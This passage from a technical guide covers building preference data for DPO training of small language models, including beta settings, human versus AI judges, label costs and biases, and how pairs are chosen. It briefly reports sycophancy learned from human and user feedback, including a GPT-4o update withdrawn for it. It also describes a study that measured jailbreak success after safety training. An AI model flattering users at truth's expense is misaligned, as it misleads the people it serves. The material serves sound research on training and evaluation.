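where Δ is the gap between the two answers in log-probability gained since the reference model, and Δ<sub>*r*</sub> is the difference between their ratings. The expression in brackets is zero when Δ equals Δ<sub>*r*</sub>/β<sub>1</sub>, so a smaller β<sub>1</sub> demands a larger gap for the same difference in ratings. The best value was 0.1 at 7B, which asks for a gap of 10 per rating point. At 1.7B it was 0.005, which asks for a gap of 200.

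Viano and colleagues suggest that model size affects how much training should rely on the ratings. But their 1.7B model, unlike their 7B one, had not been through SFT, and a model that can't yet hold a conversation has to move much further from its starting point. The retuning for the 1.7B model may therefore reflect its lack of SFT as much as its size.

These findings cast doubt on some of the other small-model results. Li used the same learning rate at every size, for both full training and LoRA. Ando and Harada list a single set of hyperparameters for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, which could explain the fall at 70B. Li, Ando and Harada, and Rahman and colleagues all set beta to 0.1. Mahadik and colleagues tested only lower values on their main dataset, and the lowest, 0.01, gave the best combined score at every size. Their data and tasks were different, so this result doesn't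 make 0.01 a better default, but none of the three studies that used 0.1 shows what its small models could do with a well-chosen beta.

The worst failure at this scale may also be due to training settings. ORPO, a method that adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss, cut Llama-3.2-3B's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12 in experiments by Sinha and colleagues. But it lowered SmolLM3-3B's score by only 0.14, and it had the highest average in Li's test of 20 DPO variants on a 1.5B model. A 3B model is evidently not too small for ORPO, so after such a collapse, a lower learning rate is worth trying before abandoning the method or the model.

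## Collecting judgments from people or from an AI judge

A team can ask people or another language model to decide which answer in a preference pair is better. People may have knowledge of the task that general models lack, but they are slow and often disagree with one another. An AI judge is cheap and fairly consistent, but it tends to repeat the same mistakes throughout a dataset, and the trained model can learn them.

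### Asking people

Labelers first need written criteria, including what to do when two good qualities conflict, as when one answer is accurate but curt and the other is friendly but slightly wrong. For summaries, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of six qualities, from essence to style, with more weight on the earlier ones. The list comes from the instructions that Stiennon and colleagues gave their human labelers, but in *RLTHF* it is part of the prompt for an AI judge.

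The labeling software should show the two answers in random order and hide where each came from. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a study in which 100 annotators from a university compared answers presented this way, saying separately which looked more human and which they preferred. A team that cares about both accuracy and tone can likewise ask about each separately.

The next choice is whether to allow ties. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale with no tie option, which was used for early versions of Claude. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets rarely let people express indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. But real ties can be common. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs as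 equally good. If they had been forced to choose, about two fifths of the labels would have been nearly random. It is usually better to allow ties and leave those pairs out of training.

It also helps to record how much better the chosen answer is. Viano and colleagues point out that a label recording only which answer was chosen doesn't show whether both answers were good, both were bad, or one was far better than the other.

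Before the main batch, all labelers should judge a shared set of pairs so that the team can measure agreement and rewrite unclear instructions. Whoever wrote the criteria should check a random sample from each later batch. If a check of 100 pairs finds 20 errors, the batch's true error rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent.

Lambert says a typical small contract with a labeling vendor costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, and that much of the early data is thrown away. Because the schedule is tight, the buyer needs working training and evaluation code before the first delivery, or it will learn too late what to ask the vendor to change.

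### Setting up an AI judge

The simplest format is a pairwise verdict. Xu and colleagues give the judge the task, the criteria and both answers, then ask for a short rationale followed by "A" or "B". In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B for 32 verdicts on each pair, randomizing the order of the answers each time, and used the majority verdict as the label.

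Judges can also score each answer on a rubric, as in UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent open preference dataset labeled by AI. Developers typically pair a prompt's highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Scoring lets them build several pairs without a separate comparison for each, but the scores depend on how strict the judge is. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that AI judges were stricter than experts about whether an answer met a rubric item. Strictness does little harm if it affects both answers equally, but if different judges score the two answers, a difference in strictness can change which answer is marked as preferred.

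Developers can also write principles and have the judge pick the answer that fits them better, an approach called constitutional AI. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first system trained on AI feedback, in 2022, used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Written principles let outsiders see and dispute what the developers asked for, but how the judge interprets a word like "harmful" still depends on its training.

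Many judge prompts don't allow ties. Xu and colleagues told the judge to pick an answer even if both seemed equal, and *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) includes a prompt that tells GPT-4 to choose randomly in such cases. But a model may not choose randomly. If it tends to pick the first or the longer answer when it finds no difference, the dataset will contain that bias. It is safer to ask twice, with the order swapped, and drop any pair on which the verdict changes.

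### Agreement between people and AI judges

The share of identical verdicts can mislead, because two judges who nearly always pick the same side will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e},$$

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests of helpfulness, two AI judges agreed 84 percent of the time and two people 80 percent, but the kappas were 0.44 and 0.58. By the formula, chance alone would have produced about 71 percent agreement between the AI judges and 52 percent between the people.

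Agreement also depends on the task. The table combines Banerjee and colleagues' figures with results on persuasive arguments from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), dementia-care conversations from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), and rubric violations from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). The research-assistant figure comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists* and the interface figures from *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026).

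| What the judges assessed | Agreement between people | Agreement of an AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80% | 72% and 76% with two individuals |
| Summaries | 60% | 78% and 66% with two individuals |
| Persuasive arguments | 56% | 72% with the majority |
| Dementia-care conversations | not given | 81% with the majority |
| Answers from an AI research assistant | not given | 75% with the majority of experts |
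| Violations of a rubric | 89% | 87% |
| Advice on improving a user interface | kappa 0.72 | kappa 0.48 for GPT-5.4, 0.59 for GPT-5.5 |

Banerjee and colleagues found that people and AI judges agreed most when they applied a specific rule, and that people agreed least about persuasiveness. Their figures are rough because the human verdicts came from two of the authors, who judged only 50 pairs per task.

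The figures for persuasive arguments make the AI judge look better than it was. Agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one other person, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks. If each person sides with the majority view with probability *q*, two people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This equals 56 percent when *q* is about 0.67. The judge's 72 percent agreement with the majority should therefore be compared with a typical person's 67 percent, which makes its lead much smaller than the one in the table.

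Some human labels are a poor standard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models and crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 papers. The models agreed with the coders more closely than the crowd workers did in 11 of them. Average agreement with the coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI judge can therefore be better than inexpensive crowd labels and still be unreliable.

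### What a label costs

By recent estimates, a human label costs between 8 cents and $1.30, and an AI label costs no more than about 2 cents. The table combines Banerjee and colleagues' figures with prices from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), *Balancing the Budget* (2025) and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026).

| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 (estimate) | $0.010 to $0.019 |
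| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10 to $0.70 | not given |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | about $0.001 |

The last row is for marking hate speech in short comments, which takes far less reading than comparing two answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators needed about 7 minutes to compare two long answers based on a document. At $15 an hour, each comparison would cost $1.75 in wages alone.

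AI labels can still be expensive. GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost roughly $10,000. Banerjee and colleagues spent $1,068 on a helpfulness dataset of about 105,000 pairs, and $1,053 of that went to judging because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. Sharma and colleagues point out that a comparison can cost more than a demonstration from the same model, since the model has to read two answers. That is another reason to try SFT on the judge's own answers first.

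### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise (random errors) and low bias (errors in a consistent direction), while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The Bradley-Terry model shows how each affects training.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time, and a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. If *p* is the true preference rate and ε the share of flipped labels, the data will show A winning at the rate

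$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

A reward model fitted to these data learns a score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds. The gap would be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 with clean labels, but is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 with noisy ones. In DPO with beta at 0.1, the best-fitting gap in log-probability falls from about 22 to 8.5. The model still learns that A is better, but less strongly. More labels with the same error rate would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise, but wouldn't bring it back to 2.20.

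Now suppose that a judge automatically picks the longer answer a quarter of the time and otherwise prefers A at the true rate of 90 percent. A then wins 92.5 percent of comparisons when it is longer and 67.5 percent when it is shorter, which correspond to score gaps of 2.51 and 0.73. A reward model that scores quality and length separately fits both gaps by giving A 1.62 for its better quality and the longer answer 0.89 for its length. Length then counts for more than half as much as A's advantage in quality. Collecting more labels from this judge would not correct the error, because they would have the same bias.

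Xu and colleagues tried to remove noise from two sets of human labels. They trained a reward model on all of the original labels, then flipped those that contradicted its predictions. This changed 25 percent of the labels in the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF and 20 percent in a set of Reddit summaries. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on each version. Using the revised labels instead of the originals raised its win rate over the SFT checkpoint from 51.0 to 55.7 percent on dialogue and from 59.4 to 60.2 percent on summaries. Many of the flipped labels were probably mistakes, but this method doesn't separate careless labels from the considered views of a minority, so it may also remove real differences in taste.

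### Biases to check for

Both people and AI judges tend to favor longer answers, and this bias accounted for about 5 percentage points in Stiennon and colleagues' results. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for answers that are as concise as possible in their grading prompts. A team can also check for this bias by comparing the judge's verdicts on pairs of answers of similar length with its verdicts on the other pairs.

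A bias toward the first or second position is easier to measure. Each pair in Banerjee and colleagues' data received 32 votes, and on average 91.9 percent of them matched the pair's majority for helpfulness and 88.1 percent for summaries. If position alone decided a pair, the votes would split almost evenly, with about 43 percent in the minority. So position could have decided at most about 19 percent of the helpfulness pairs and 28 percent of the summary pairs. The real shares are probably lower, since close pairs also produce split votes. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise, and asking about each pair in both orders shows which pairs it affects.

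AI judges may also favor their own style. Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the finished models because GPT models had supplied the training labels. Measuring this bias requires comparing how often a judge picks answers from its own model family with how often people pick them without knowing the source, since those answers may be better. If people pick them 50 percent of the time and the judge picks them 60 percent of the time, the bias is 10 percentage points.

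Some judges also approve too much. In the study of user-interface advice, GPT-5.4 approved 43 percent of the cases it should have rejected.

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth, often comes from the human labels. Someone who states an opinion in a prompt and then compares two replies may find the agreeable one more helpful, and training on that label teaches the model to agree. Lambert notes that labeling instructions often don't cover this tendency, and that the researcher John Schulman has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Having someone else judge removes the personal stake but makes live conversations with several turns impractical.

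Feedback from ordinary users carries the same risk. The data-labeling company Toloka reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after a reward based on user feedback made the model sycophantic. To test whether a judge favors sycophantic answers, a team can write two versions of each prompt, with the user holding opposite opinions, and count how often the judge's verdict on the same answers changes.

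### Human and AI labels compared

Early tests, such as one by Lee and colleagues in 2023, compared equal numbers of examples labeled by people and by AI. Lambert writes that academic studies have found AI preference data to work about as well as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Xu and colleagues' experiment is useful because they changed only the labels, keeping the pairs and the 3-billion-parameter model the same. The table gives percentage win rates over the SFT checkpoint. The last two rows combine GPT-4o's labels with corrected human labels for 6 to 7 percent of the pairs.

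| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| People, original labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| People, corrected labels | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with people judging selected pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |

For summaries, training on GPT-4o's labels worked about as well as training on the original human labels. For dialogue, neither set of labels produced a clear improvement over SFT, given the margin of error of about 1.5 points on a test of 4,000 prompts. Labels from the cheaper GPT-4o mini reached only 56.4 percent on summaries, so the choice of AI judge mattered more there than the choice between GPT-4o and people.

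Banerjee and colleagues instead asked what a fixed budget buys for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For $1,000, a team gets about 770 human pairs or roughly 98,000 AI-made helpfulness pairs. The AI-made data did at least as well at every budget where they tested both. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models overtook their best AI-trained versions on helpfulness, but none did on summaries. The study is a fair test of what money buys, but because the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, it is a poor test of label quality. An AI judge also decided the final scores.

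The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers which of two Reddit comments is better from their scores, so its labels come from people but cost almost nothing. In their experiments, SFT and DPO on these data left all three models scoring lower on helpfulness than before this training. Comments can win votes by being funny or visible, and they don't read like an assistant's answers.

### Asking people only about some pairs

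Xu and colleagues got the best results in their table by choosing which pairs people judged. GPT-4o first labeled all the pairs, and the team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. They kept the labels that the reward model's scores strongly supported, reversed those the scores strongly contradicted, and had people judge the uncertain pairs. Each human label counted four times in the next round of training. After several rounds, the team used the reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

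The result is probably better than a new project would get. The corrected labels stood in for people's answers, and producing them had required human labels for the entire dataset. A team starting from nothing would get noisier answers from its labelers.

Routing can also depend on the type of question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a router that sends questions to an AI by default, and to people only for a few types of question that people with internet access clearly answer better. A company could add its own types, such as questions about internal policy, local law or regional customs. It may need its own staff to answer them, since privacy rules can keep outside labelers from seeing the data.

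An AI judge may also understand some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used Qwen3-4B to predict the choices of many simulated people, each described by a profile. They scored the labels for each person as 1 minus the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's actual choice, counting a bought label as free of error. Since the true choices are unknown before anyone asks, three larger models estimated where the predictions were likely to be wrong. The value of asking person *i* about one more pair is then roughly

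$$\frac{s}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

where *s* is the estimated error on that pair, *M* the number of pairs per person, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> the person's priority and *U*<sub>*i*</sub> their current score. A lower ρ favors people whom the labels represent badly. In the main setting, with ρ at −5, a question to someone with a score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative one to someone with a score of 0.9.

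This setting also doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of the people. Models trained entirely on true labels predicted preferences better than models trained entirely on AI labels, and using true labels for 20 percent of the pairs closed 75 to 86 percent of that gap. All the preferences were synthetic, so the results show that the method works when profiles describe people well. The formula also makes it clear that someone must decide whose preferences count. Choosing an ordinary AI judge or a group of contractors also makes that decision, but without anyone having to state it.

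### Whether a small model can judge its own answers

A model of 1 to 3 billion parameters is probably a poor judge of anything subtle without training. In Ando and Harada's citation study, Llama 1B started at chance and Llama 3B only slightly above it.

Training can make a small model much better at judging. With human labels for 6 percent of the data, Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 89.6 percent accuracy on held-out dialogue pairs, compared with 74.7 percent for GPT-4o. Another reward model had corrected the labels used to measure accuracy, which probably made them easier to predict. When the 8-billion-parameter model refined its own training set without human labels, its accuracy rose only from 75.0 to 75.7 percent over five rounds, so repeated self-judgment gave it almost no new information about what people wanted.

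A small model trained on trusted comparisons can therefore be a useful judge, but a team should first check its judgments against people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated the answers used to test two locally run judges, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97. Ratings this consistent make a good reference set because any large disagreement with them is probably due to the judge.

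### Marking the parts that need fixing

CH-Wang and colleagues had four annotators read pairs of answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mark the passages (spans) they liked or disliked, tick reasons, and choose the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, and each new version became the chosen answer in a pair with the version before it. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9 percent longer than just choosing the better answer, presumably because the annotators spent most of the time reading.

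Other people then compared the trained models' answers to new prompts.

| Training | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
| Ordinary A/B pairs | 1465 |
| Fully rewritten answer chosen over the original | 1612 |
| Each rewriting step as a separate pair | 1634 |

The stepwise pairs led the A/B pairs by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons. The size of the lead is uncertain because it rests on 263 human comparisons over 40 prompts, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 247 points. Full rewrites did almost as well, so splitting the rewrites into steps added little.

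Training the model to imitate the rewritten answers through SFT didn't help, but further training that compared those same answers with the originals raised the rating by 235 points. The model had used the annotators' comments to write better answers, which it couldn't have done with ordinary A/B labels. The team used validation data to choose the loss for each kind of pair. Ordinary DPO sometimes led to degenerate text when the two answers differed by a single edit.

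## Building the pairs

A judge can only rank the answers a team provides, so the choice of answers determines which differences the small model can learn. The answers can come from the model being trained, from other models, or from edits to an existing answer.

### Where the two answers come from

The simplest way to build pairs is to sample several answers to each prompt from the small model itself, score them, and pair the best with the worst. Both answers have the same general style, so style is less likely to indicate which one was chosen, and the rejected answers contain mistakes the model really makes. But the chosen answer can't be better than the model's best sample. The rejected answer doesn't have to be the worst, since Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which pairing the best answer with a random other one worked about as well.

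A teacher model can write chosen answers that are better than the small model's own, which then serve as the rejected ones. The teacher's answers contain things the small model couldn't have written, and teams often skip the judge because they assume the teacher's answer is always right. In several experiments, though, pairing teacher answers with the small model's answers did worse than every alternative tested.

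Teams can also take both answers from other models and label the stronger model's answer as better, as Geng and colleagues did. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked such labels against known answers. The check could separate the two answers in only 18 to 24 percent of pairs. In most of the rest, both answers were wrong. Among the pairs it could separate, the label was right 85 to 89 percent of the time on agent tasks, which take several steps, but only about 67 percent of the time on reasoning tasks. Training on pairs from one model family, ZeroSearch, lowered an 8B student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

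Editing a prompt can isolate a single difference between the chosen and rejected answers. For *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute took prompts with explicit constraints and had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to relax one constraint. The answer to the relaxed prompt broke the original constraint, so it became the rejected answer to the original prompt. The roughly 20,000 resulting pairs clearly improved IFEval scores. Similar synthetic datasets for mathematics and code didn't improve the skills they targeted.

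Editing could also fix the earlier pair of replies to the panicking speaker, in which the warm reply was longer. The team could make the rejected answer by keeping the warm reply's advice and replacing "That sounds stressful" with "Here is a plan", so that only the sympathy is missing. CH-Wang and colleagues found that such small edits need care with ordinary DPO.

### How much the chosen answer matters

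Pan and colleagues tested the effects of the chosen and rejected answers separately. They collected five answers to each prompt from two public datasets, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the 8B Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint with DPO on different combinations. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
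|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. A better chosen answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better answers on both sides and keeping the gap about the same raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

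Imitation alone could produce much of this gain. SFT on only the best UltraFeedback answers reached a win rate of 35.8, close to DPO's 36.5. The rejected answers made more difference on other tests. The IFEval score stayed at about 74 after SFT but rose to 77.4 after DPO with the worst answers as the rejected ones. The TruthfulQA score reached 62.2 with DPO, compared with 57.1 with SFT.

### When only the rejected answer changes

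In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the chosen answers fixed and found that the source of the rejected ones affected performance. They first trained Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems. For another 24,000 problems, they paired a GPT-4o solution that passed every test with another model's solution that failed at least one. After training on these pairs, the 14B model solved 59.7 percent of new problems when the original 14B model had written all the rejected solutions. As they replaced these with solutions from a 1B Llama model, the score rose steadily to 63.3 percent.

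The 7B student is the smallest one trained, so its results are the most relevant to small models. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved, both when the software samples answers at random and when it always takes the most probable token.

| Training of the 7B student | Random samples | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o's solutions | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| The same, then SFT on the chosen solutions | 56.3 | 59.6 |
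| DPO, rejected solutions from a 0.5B model | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| DPO, rejected solutions from a 1.5B model | 57.4 | 59.8 |
| DPO, rejected solutions from a 3B model | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| DPO, rejected solutions from the original 7B model | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| DPO, rejected solutions from the student itself | 52.7 | 58.6 |

When the student sampled its answers randomly, DPO with its own mistakes as the rejected solutions made it worse. When it always chose the most probable token, the gap between the best and worst sources of rejected solutions shrank from 5.8 points to 1.9. So the choice of source mainly affected how reliable the student's random samples were. The 0.5B model also generated the rejected solutions with about 8 percent of the estimated compute that the 7B model needed.

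Cai and colleagues conclude that a useful rejected answer looks like real work on the task but is fairly improbable under the reference model. For students of 14B and above, using gibberish of the same length as the rejected answers gave almost no improvement over SFT on the chosen solutions. Real wrong programs helped at every size, even when the team moved them to different problems, so part of the gain didn't come from correcting specific mistakes. To test the effect of probability, the team had each source model write eight candidates per problem, then selected either less probable or more probable ones. When the 1.5B model wrote the candidates, the 14B student scored 63.1 percent after training with the less probable ones and 61.9 percent with the more probable ones.

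The two studies are compatible because they varied different properties of the rejected answers. Pan and colleagues varied how highly a reward model scored them. Cai's rejected solutions were all wrong, but they came from sources that differed in how probable their mistakes were under the student's reference model. Cai's chosen solutions had all passed their tests, so there was little left to gain from improving them. A team should therefore improve the chosen answers first, then look for rejected answers that are on topic and clearly worse but don't contain the model's most likely mistakes.

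The advantage of smaller models may not carry over to students below 7B. A 1B student has few smaller models to draw on, and a very small one may write something close to gibberish. Selection by probability is easier to transfer, since it also helped when the 14B model wrote the candidates for the 14B student. A team with a 1B model could sample several wrong answers from it and use one with a lower probability under the reference model as the rejected answer. The team should compare this with random selection, because a weak model's own mistakes may already be varied enough. In Li's mathematics experiments, DPO on a 0.5B model's own attempts did as well as SFT on correct solutions.

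### On-policy and off-policy answers

Cai's results seem to contradict the usual advice to train on the model's own answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) made an early argument for that advice. It groups methods that sample from the model with methods that lower the probability of rejected answers, because both concentrate probability on some good answers instead of spreading it over all of them. On-policy pairs also show the model's current mistakes, whereas an off-policy pair may correct an answer the model would never give.

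The Tülu 3 team found that adding the SFT model's own answers improved average performance over using only other models' answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared the two sources with the same DPO method and the same reward model labeling the pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding. Off-policy pairs did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. The benchmark has only 805 prompts across all its categories, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

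Mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs worked better than using either alone. On the Tülu checkpoint, an equal mix reached a win rate of 20.6, compared with 15.2 for on-policy and 14.2 for off-policy pairs, with the same number of pairs each time. Even a small share of the model's own answers can help. When Pan and colleagues used on-policy rejected answers in 10 percent of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4, although the TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points. Raising the share to 20 percent brought no further gain.

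How a team mixes on-policy and off-policy answers also matters. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tülu checkpoint on pairs with one answer of each kind. Before DPO, the checkpoint averaged 16.9 on three benchmarks. The average rose to 29.4 when either answer could be the preferred one and to 23.4 when the on-policy answer was always preferred, but fell to 15.9 when the off-policy answer was always preferred. Half the answers were on-policy in all three cases, so the lower scores came from always preferring the same source.

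### When the source gives away the label

The same problem is clearer in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts. They then tried to get harmful answers from each model with 100 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on three of the models, so lower is safer.

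| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best answer over its worst | 16 | 3 | 29 |
| Best over worst answer from 11 models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Original human-labeled pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers in the first two rows. With only 100 prompts, the differences between those two rows are uncertain, but the failures in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance. General benchmarks didn't reveal the problem, since models trained on similarly built pairs for general prompts scored about the same whichever source the team used.

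Wang and colleagues think the models learned surface cues that distinguished GPT-4o's writing from the models' own. A simple classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Removing one obvious cue at a time didn't help. Matching average lengths lowered the success rate of attacks on one model only from 51 to 49 percent, and cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60 percent.

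Wrong labels are another possible explanation. The models had already been through safety SFT, so some of their own answers were probably sound refusals. Always marking the model's answer as rejected would make those refusals less likely too. Either way, a judge should choose the preferred answer in each safety pair, and that should sometimes be the model's own.

In Cai's experiments, a response's source also revealed its label, but DPO still helped. Those students had already learned to imitate GPT-4o, so its style was less new to them, and tests had confirmed that every rejected program was wrong. Teams without such tests can use Wang's check, which is to train a simple classifier on the finished pairs. If the classifier predicts the labels of new pairs almost perfectly from features such as headings, length and common phrases, the team should mix the sources more evenly before training.

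### Choosing the prompts

Adding new prompts helps more than adding pairs for old ones. In the Tülu 3 experiments, DPO results improved as the number of different prompts grew, but expanding the dataset to 383,000 pairs using the same 64,000 prompts barely changed average performance. Prompts the model hadn't seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and the final recipe included both.

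Vague prompts can produce bad pairs. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, found that clear prompts improved both the best and the worst of a model's sampled answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite prompts that led to low-scoring answers, then sampled new answers and built new pairs. With DPO on Llama 3 8B, this raised the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 11.9 to 18.8. Filtering the original data by reward instead lowered it to 9.0. On Mistral 7B, rewriting helped less, raising the rate from 13.0 to 14.6.

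Rewriting a prompt costs about $0.0026, but it can change the task. In a human check, 88.4 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original intent. Real users will also keep writing vague prompts. If the model should respond to them by asking what the user means, the team should keep some vague prompts and choose answers that ask for clarification.

### Near ties, filtering and length

In about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, the two answers' scores are less than one point apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports training Llama 3 8B on equal-sized samples of easy, medium and hard pairs, where harder pairs have closer scores. Results got worse as the pairs got harder. One reason may be that many near ties have the wrong label. Another is that similar answers share much of their text, so making the rejected answer less probable can make the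 preferred one less probable too.

Nearly tied pairs can still contain a good answer to imitate. Pang and colleagues used DPO on the clearer pairs, then SFT on the chosen answers from 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5. The adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.4 with DPO on all pairs to 14.4, but the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 20.4 to 16.6. Raising the cutoff to 1 point lowered the AlpacaEval result to 6.5, so discarding near ties is the safer default.

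The widest score gaps aren't always best either. He and colleagues had a judge score answers from 0 to 9 and got better results from gaps of 2 or 3 than from gaps of 1 or gaps of 4 or more. Pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 worked much better than those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less, in line with Pan's results. He and colleagues then added their selection rules one at a time, keeping the dataset at 14,000 pairs.

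| Pairs used for DPO on the 8B Tülu checkpoint | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 34.0 |
| Judge compares two answers directly | 40.4 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 42.2 |
| Also require a moderate score gap | 42.6 |
| Also require high scores | 44.0 |
| Also mix on-policy and off-policy answers | 44.6 |
| Also prefer prompts whose answers get similar scores | 45.7 |

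The last rule is compatible with discarding near ties. It favors prompts on which different models do about equally well, but the team still picks pairs with a moderate gap from the answers to those prompts. The exact cutoffs depend on the judge and its scale, so a team should read pairs on both sides of a proposed cutoff before applying it.

Filtering pairs for correctness sometimes helps less than expected. For one set of instruction-following pairs, the Tülu 3 team used programs to remove chosen answers that broke their constraints. The filtered data improved IFEval by only 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average, so the team used the unfiltered set in its final recipe. In *Decomposing the Delta*, an 8B reasoning model improved slightly even when the chosen solution had the wrong final answer and the rejected one had the right answer. The model evidently learns more from such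 pairs than which final answer is correct. Still, pairs that favored the right answer worked best, raising the mathematics score from 71.1 to 73.0 percent, so this result is no reason to reverse labels deliberately.

To balance length, the team should match each pair in which the chosen answer is longer with one in which it is shorter by about the same number of tokens, and drop the unmatched pairs. Length then stops predicting which answer was chosen, although longer answers can still win when they are better. If the chosen answer is longer in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, matching leaves at most 6,000 pairs. Picking a different rejected answer from the available samples often avoids having to drop a pair.

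### How many pairs to build

The number of pairs varies widely between recipes. Ando and Harada used 1,206 human judgments to change how a 1B model answered one narrow question. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for safety, Cai and colleagues about 24,000 for code, and the 8B version of Tülu 3 used 271,409 for general ability. Selecting pairs can reduce the number needed. In *Decomposing the Delta*, the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500.

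For a narrow task, a few thousand carefully checked pairs are a reasonable start. The team can train one model on half of the pairs and another on all of them. If both models do equally well on new prompts, more pairs of the same kind probably won't help, and the money is better spent on new kinds of prompts or better chosen answers.

### From prompt to finished pair

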